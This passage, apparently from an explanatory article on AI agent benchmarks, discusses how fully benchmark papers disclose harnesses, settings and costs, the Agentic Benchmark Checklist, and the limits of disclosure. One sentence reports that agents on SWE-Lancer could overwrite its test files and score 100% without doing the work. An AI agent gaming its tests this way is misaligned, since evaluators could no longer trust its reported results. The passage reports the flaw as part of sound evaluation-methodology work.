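The card for masking would differ only in the Context row, so a reader could confirm that the team had changed just one component. Cards for Claude Code and OpenCode would differ in most rows.

The required fields do not include the prompt wording, harness version or model settings, so two agents with different instructions could have identical cards. For example, such a card would not have shown the 25-word limit that lowered Claude Code's test results in April 2026.

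### How much benchmark papers disclose

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) report in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* that benchmark papers often leave out this kind of information. They began the audit after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model that differed by about ten points. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still could not tell whether the scores were comparable.

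One person read eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena and GAIA, and four that introduced older benchmarks for plain models (HumanEval, MMLU, GSM8K and MBPP). The same person also read each paper's public code and scored the paper on five fields, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. A paper's overall score is the average of the fields that apply to it.

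| Field | What a paper should state | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, tasks used, version of the scoring code | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Name and version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule, exact environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling, number of attempts, date of the run | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
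| Failures | Number of failures of each kind, linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| **Overall** | | **0.38** | **0.66** |

AgentBench had the highest score among the agent benchmarks, at 0.70, while SWE-bench and GAIA each scored 0.20. No agent paper received full marks for its harness, mainly because none identified its environment exactly. Several named a container image by its tag, but a maintainer can later attach the same tag to a new image. A digest identifies the image exactly because it is calculated from the image's contents and changes whenever they do.

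The exact scores deserve some caution. SWE-bench and AgentBench both stated how they sampled answers, made one attempt per task and did not give the dates of their runs, yet SWE-bench received half marks for inference settings and AgentBench received full marks. MBPP received full marks for cost because its paper reported the computing used in training, but the SWE-bench paper also reported this and received zero. The gap in cost scores between the two groups is therefore partly due to inconsistent scoring. The harness field slightly raises the agent papers' average, since the other four fields average 0.36, although Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it lowers the average.

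The audit covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not the many later papers that tested agents on them. For example, the original SWE-bench paper tested models without an agent harness, so it scored zero in the harness field. Even so, strict auditing doesn't easily explain why none of the eight agent papers reported the tokens, time or money spent on running the models.

Every zero came from missing information, not from a false statement. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore recommend that harnesses record these details automatically, and they wrote patches of about 30 lines that make two open-source harnesses save the details to a file after each run.

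### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Benchmark developers also have to report how far their scores can be trusted. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote a checklist for this purpose. Two of its parts concern whether the tasks measure the intended ability and whether the scoring recognises success. The third has 13 items on reporting:

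- Openness and purpose (six items): public data and scoring code, protection against models having seen the tasks, plans for updates, a clear account of the ability being measured, and a statement of whether the benchmark evaluates models or whole agents.
- Known flaws (three items): efforts to prevent and correct them, a discussion of their likely effect, and an estimate of its size.
- Interpretation (four items): statistical uncertainty, advice on reading the results despite the flaws, results for people or other non-AI baselines, and results for trivial agents.

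Running a trivial agent as a baseline takes little effort and can reveal flaws in a benchmark's scoring. On the airline tasks of tau-bench, 38% of requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the scoring counts an attempt at one of these as successful if the agent leaves the records alone. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent with GPT-4o.

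Zhu, Jin and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks, and none met all 13 items. Eight included no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design. SWE-bench Verified missed at least eight items, including the one on statistical uncertainty. Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, met nine.

A benchmark can score well on reporting and still be unsound. SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming work, met seven reporting items, more than SWE-bench Verified, but agents could overwrite its test files and score 100% without doing any of the work. Each item also counts equally, so a missing plan for updates lowers the reporting score as much as missing confidence intervals do.

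### The limits of disclosure

Companies may not want to publish their prompts. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept a hash instead, which is a short code calculated from the text. Two papers that give the same hash almost certainly used the same prompt, but if the hashes differ, readers cannot tell whether someone corrected a comma or rewrote the instructions. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) ask for full prompts but allow exceptions for privacy, anonymity and confidentiality. A company that sells a harness will probably cite confidentiality, so product comparisons are likely to remain less open than academic ones.

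Descriptions of agents quickly go out of date because new versions are released often. Liu and Han had to use several versions of Claude Code, from 2.1.259 to 2.1.280. During their study, DeepSeek also retired DeepSeek-V4-Flash and began serving its successor under the same name. An accurate card from a few weeks earlier could therefore describe an agent that nobody can run any more. If the card includes the version and date, readers can at least see that this has happened.

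Disclosure also takes authors' time. Baltes and colleagues distinguish what authors must report from what they should report, and let them put much of the detail in supplementary material. They contrast this with guidelines for human-computer interaction research, which ask for a prompt only if it is central to a paper's claims. That rule is easier to follow but works poorly for agents, because an author may not know that a line of the prompt matters until somebody removes it. Automatic records avoid much of this problem, since the harness already has the prompts, versions and token counts.

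Even complete disclosure would not prevent a team from trying ten harnesses and publishing a card only for the one that favoured its model. Zhang and colleagues mention such deliberate selection as an open problem. Writing down the plan before the runs, as in the worked example, makes this selection harder.

A card can also reveal a difference between agents without showing whether it affects their scores. Suppose one agent scores 6 points higher than another, and their cards show that they shorten history differently and that only one checks its work. Either feature could explain the gap, as could both together, the prompts, or chance. To narrow down the possibilities, Zhang and colleagues also propose measures from the logs, such as how often an agent recovers within a few steps of an error. They call the resulting explanations "descriptive comovement, not causal". Finding the cause still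 requires changing each feature separately, and then both together, with the same model and tasks.
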